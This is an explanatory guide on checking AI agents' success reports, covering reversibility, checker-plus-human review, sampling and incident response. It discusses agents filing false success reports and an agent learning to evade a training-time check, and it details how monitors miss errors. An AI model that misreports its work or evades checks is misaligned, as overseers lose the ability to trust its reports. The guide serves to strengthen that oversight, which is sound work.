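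To reward accurate reports, a developer needs independent evidence of which reports are accurate. Simulated environments are a good place to start because software can read their state directly. The developer should also keep at least one different kind of check out of training. If the check used in training finds fewer and fewer false reports but the other check doesn't, the agent has probably learned to get past the first check rather than to report more accurately.

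## Deciding which reports to check

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured an average of 525 seconds per review for their most accurate summary display. At that rate, a person would need about 146 hours to check 1,000 reports. Few overseers have that much time, yet Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. An overseer therefore needs to plan which reports a person should review, which ones software can check, and when.

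### Sorting tasks by harm and reversibility

The overseer can check a report after the agent acts on it if someone could still undo a mistake after finding it. Otherwise, the overseer has to check before the agent acts, because a later check can only reveal the damage.

Many actions are harder to undo than they look. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action:

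- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The person or agent restoring it already has permission to do so, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An email fails the last condition as soon as someone reads it, even if the sender can still delete it. Actions also get harder to undo over time. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they recovered the original text but erased the changes another person had made since. A check after the action should therefore have a deadline, such as the time the shop ships the lamp.

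Some reversible mistakes still do serious harm. A company can correct a payroll record, but its staff may have missed their rent by then. A wrong report can also do harm when the agent has changed nothing. Waghmare and Sufi put 62% of the 536 agent tools they rated in the safest class, which is for tools that only read information. But someone who acts on a wrong tax figure may do something irreversible, so I would classify a lookup task by the decision that depends on it.

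| Task | Example | Check | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, little harm | Drafting a memo | Random sample afterwards | Checking every run would cost more than most mistakes |
| Reversible, serious harm | Changing a payroll record | State check on every run, with people reviewing what it doesn't pass | Software can read the record while there is still time to correct it |
| Irreversible, little harm | Sending a routine reply | Fixed limits on recipients beforehand, random sample afterwards | Constant approval requests would wear people out |
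| Irreversible, serious harm | Moving funds | Human review of the exact request beforehand, state check afterwards | Nobody can repair a mistake, and an approved action can still fail |
| Reversible, but the overseer can't read the state | Ordering from a shop that allows cancellation | Screenshot check, with people reviewing what it doesn't pass | The screen is often the best evidence available |

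*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks agents' actions in more detail for banks. It treats drafts as fully reversible, and payments and regulatory filings as irreversible. Its last class is creating other agents or giving them credentials, because this can multiply a mistake.

The same on-screen action can have very different consequences, since one click might open a menu and the next might delete an account. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent whose software always asks a person before uploading a file, never asks before scrolling, and uses a separate model to decide which clicks need approval.

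The agent shouldn't decide which of its own reports get checked. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks in which something they had read about a person made the final confirmation harmful. Asking the agents first whether anything should stop the confirmation reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points. They said to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was in the record they were viewing, but in only 2–14% when they had read it several screens earlier. An approval request should therefore include relevant facts from earlier screens.

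Approvals also add up quickly. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, the rules required 1,904 approvals, about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data required 1,895, so sorting actions into finer classes didn't save people any work.

### A worked example

This example combines rates from different studies, so it is only illustrative. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 success reports, 100 of them false. A state checker rejects 80% of the false reports and passes 71.3% of the true ones, roughly the rates in *VeriCUA*. People review every report it doesn't pass, including those for runs it couldn't decide. They catch 65% of the false reports they see, as in the small Magentic-UI study.

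| | True reports | False reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The checker accepts | 642 | 20 | 662 |
| People review | 258 | 80 | 338 |
| People wrongly accept | – | 28 | 28 |

The checker accepts 20 false reports and people miss another 28, so 48 go undetected. The reviews take about 49 hours. If people reviewed 338 randomly chosen reports without the checker, they would catch about 22 false ones and leave 78 undetected. If they reviewed all 1,000, they would miss 35 but need 146 hours.

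About 3% of the reports the checker accepts are false. A formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the same result:

$$\text{error rate among unreviewed reports} = p \times \frac{1-R}{1-b} = 0.1 \times \frac{0.2}{0.662} \approx 0.03$$

Here $p$ is the share of all reports that are false, $R$ is the share of false reports that people review, and $b$ is the share of all reports that they review.

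Whether people should review the accepted reports too depends on what a missed error costs. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a full check cost 27 minutes and a missed error cost 10 hours, so checking paid off when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. That calculation has to change if reviewers miss some errors. A review then pays for itself when

$$\text{chance the report is false} \times \text{chance the reviewer notices} \times \text{cost of a missed error} > \text{cost of the review}$$

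For the 338 reports that the checker didn't accept, this holds if missing an error would be worse than losing about 57 minutes of work. For the 662 it accepted, missing an error would have to be worse than losing about 7.4 hours of work. Few shopping errands would meet that threshold, but many payments would.

### When the checker and the reviewer miss the same cases

Suppose the company wants more protection and accepts a report only if the checker and a person both pass it. The checker misses 20% of false reports and people miss 35%. Multiplying the two suggests that 7% of false reports, or 7 in this example, would get past both.

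As with an agent and its verifier, that holds only if the misses are unrelated, but some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

To see the effect, split the 100 false reports into 50 easy ones and 50 hard ones:

| False reports | The checker misses | People miss |
|---|---|---|
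| Easy | 0% | 10% |
| Hard | 40% | 60% |
| All | 20% | 35% |

The overall rates are the same as before. But the 20 false reports that the checker misses are now all hard ones, and people miss 60% of those, so 12 get past both instead of 7. If people missed every report the checker missed, all 20 would get through.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, here with the numbers from the example:

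$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{checker misses}) \times P(\text{person misses}) + \text{covariance} = 0.20 \times 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.12$$

The covariance is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) leaves out the covariance and multiplies a human miss rate of 20% by an AI miss rate of 40% to get 8%. If the AI also missed every case the person missed, the true figure would be 20%.

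Overlap has the opposite effect on the original plan, in which people see only what the checker doesn't pass:

| How the misses overlap | False reports left if people review what the checker doesn't pass | False reports left if both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 48 | 7 |
| Easy and hard cases, as above | 43 | 12 |
| People miss everything the checker misses | 35 | 20 |

People miss 35 of the 100 false reports in every row. In the original plan, the more of those misses fall on reports they never see, the better they do on the rest. (The right-hand column looks much better, but requiring both to approve also means treating 258 finished tasks as failures.)

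Overlap in the original plan makes the remaining errors harder to find. If the same people later went through the accepted reports, they would find 8 of the 20 false ones in the middle case and none in the last.

### Sampling the accepted reports

Someone still has to examine some of the reports the checker accepts, because it can't detect every kind of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food-benefit payments. When the AI flagged every error it was capable of detecting, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 27.

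The accepted reports to examine should come from a random draw, and the examiner should use the best evidence available, preferably from a different source than the checker used. The share of false reports in the sample then estimates the share among all accepted reports. To estimate a rate near $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

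reports. For a rate of 3%, that is about 280 reports for a margin of two percentage points and about 1,120 for a margin of one. (These figures assume that the sample is a small part of the total.)

Finding no errors is informative too. If 1% of accepted reports were false, the chance of drawing 300 without a single false one would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. An overseer who finds none in 300 can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. That doesn't make it zero, and a clean sample can also hide two problems:

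- **A rare kind of task may be much worse.** If only 15 of the 300 reports concerned payments, the error rate for payments could be as high as 18%.
- **The examiner may have missed some.** If examiners catch only 65% of false reports, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.5%. If they miss everything the checker misses, a clean sample shows nothing.

Overseers can sample risky runs more heavily, as long as they correct for this when estimating the overall rate of false reports. Suppose they examine half of 100 long runs and find 4 false reports, then examine a tenth of 900 short runs and find 1. The estimated totals are 8 false reports among the long runs and 10 among the short ones, so about 1.8% of the 1,000 reports are false. Dividing the 5 false reports found by the 140 examined would overstate the rate, at 3.6%.

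Long runs deserve extra attention. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges that recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of web runs but only 18–48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, but a judge's accuracy on short runs is a poor guide to its accuracy on long ones. When there is a budget for human checking, Ameur and colleagues recommend random audits as the default.

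Simulations also show why an overseer should fix the sample size in advance. When they recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, the interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of cases. Someone who keeps checking until the result looks good will often stop when it looks good only by chance. Overseers who want to check results as they come in can use a "confidence sequence", a wider interval designed for repeated checking.

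Overseers can also use random checks to adjust how much people review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every decision with a confidence score below a threshold to a reviewer and spot-checks the rest at random. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, while an error found in a required review lowers it slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles near a level the overseer chooses, even if the confidence scores are poor.

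This guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With 5% spot checks, the share could still be 20 percentage points or more away from the chosen level after 100 errors. The method also assumes that reviewers catch every error in the reports they check.

A score that picks out errors better reduces the amount of work people must review. The word-count classifiers in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* could supply such a score once someone has labelled examples from the agent's own tasks. Wang and colleagues cite two systems with almost equal accuracy that needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability. One likely reason is that the second system's score picked out its errors better.

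### When to check more

Some events call for more checking than usual:

- **The model, prompt or tool layer changes.** Check every run with serious consequences until a new random sample is complete.
- **The interface changes.** Rerun the checker's own tests as well as drawing a new sample.
- **The task is unusual.** Have a person review it, since the sample probably contained nothing like it.
- **The checker's results shift.** A sudden rise in rejections or undecided runs can mean that either the agent or the checker has stopped working properly.

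The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, similarly advises organisations to define such triggers in advance. It suggests lighter review for small prompt changes than for new models. I would still draw a new sample after a prompt change, because adding a single sentence prevented most dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' test, and a later edit could undo such a gain.

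IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If reviewers rarely overrule it, they may be approving everything, or the agent may have improved. Mixing some known false reports into the queue would help show which is true.

### Responding to a false report

1. **Preserve the record.** Before fixing anything, stop the agent from retrying and copy the state as it is. Keep the screenshots, the tool's replies, the agent's exact words, the checker's verdict and the version of each component. IMDA advises making records of failures impossible to delete.
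2. **Limit the harm.** Correct the result, tell anyone who relied on the report, and pause similar tasks if their mistakes would be irreversible.
3. **Find the break.** Compare the state with the screenshot, the screenshot with the narration, and the narration with the final report. The first mismatch usually shows where the error began.
4. **Recheck similar runs.** Choose them by the cause of the error, as in the table below.
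5. **Find out why the checks missed it.** Add the case to the checker's tests, but leave it out of the random-sample estimate unless the sample found it.

| Break | Runs to recheck |
|---|---|
| Capture | Runs with the same tool layer and the same kind of page, whichever model was in use |
| Reading | Runs in which the same model had to interpret the same screen or label |
| Reporting | Runs with the same model and prompt, especially long ones |

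Suppose the lamp is missing because the tool layer took its screenshot before the shop's server had answered. The agent has used the same shop in 400 earlier runs, and in 60 of them the last screenshot came within two seconds of the click. The overseer should check the reports from all 60 against the order records, along with those from a random 50 of the other 340. If any report from those 50 is false, the diagnosis may be too narrow, and the overseer should widen the search.
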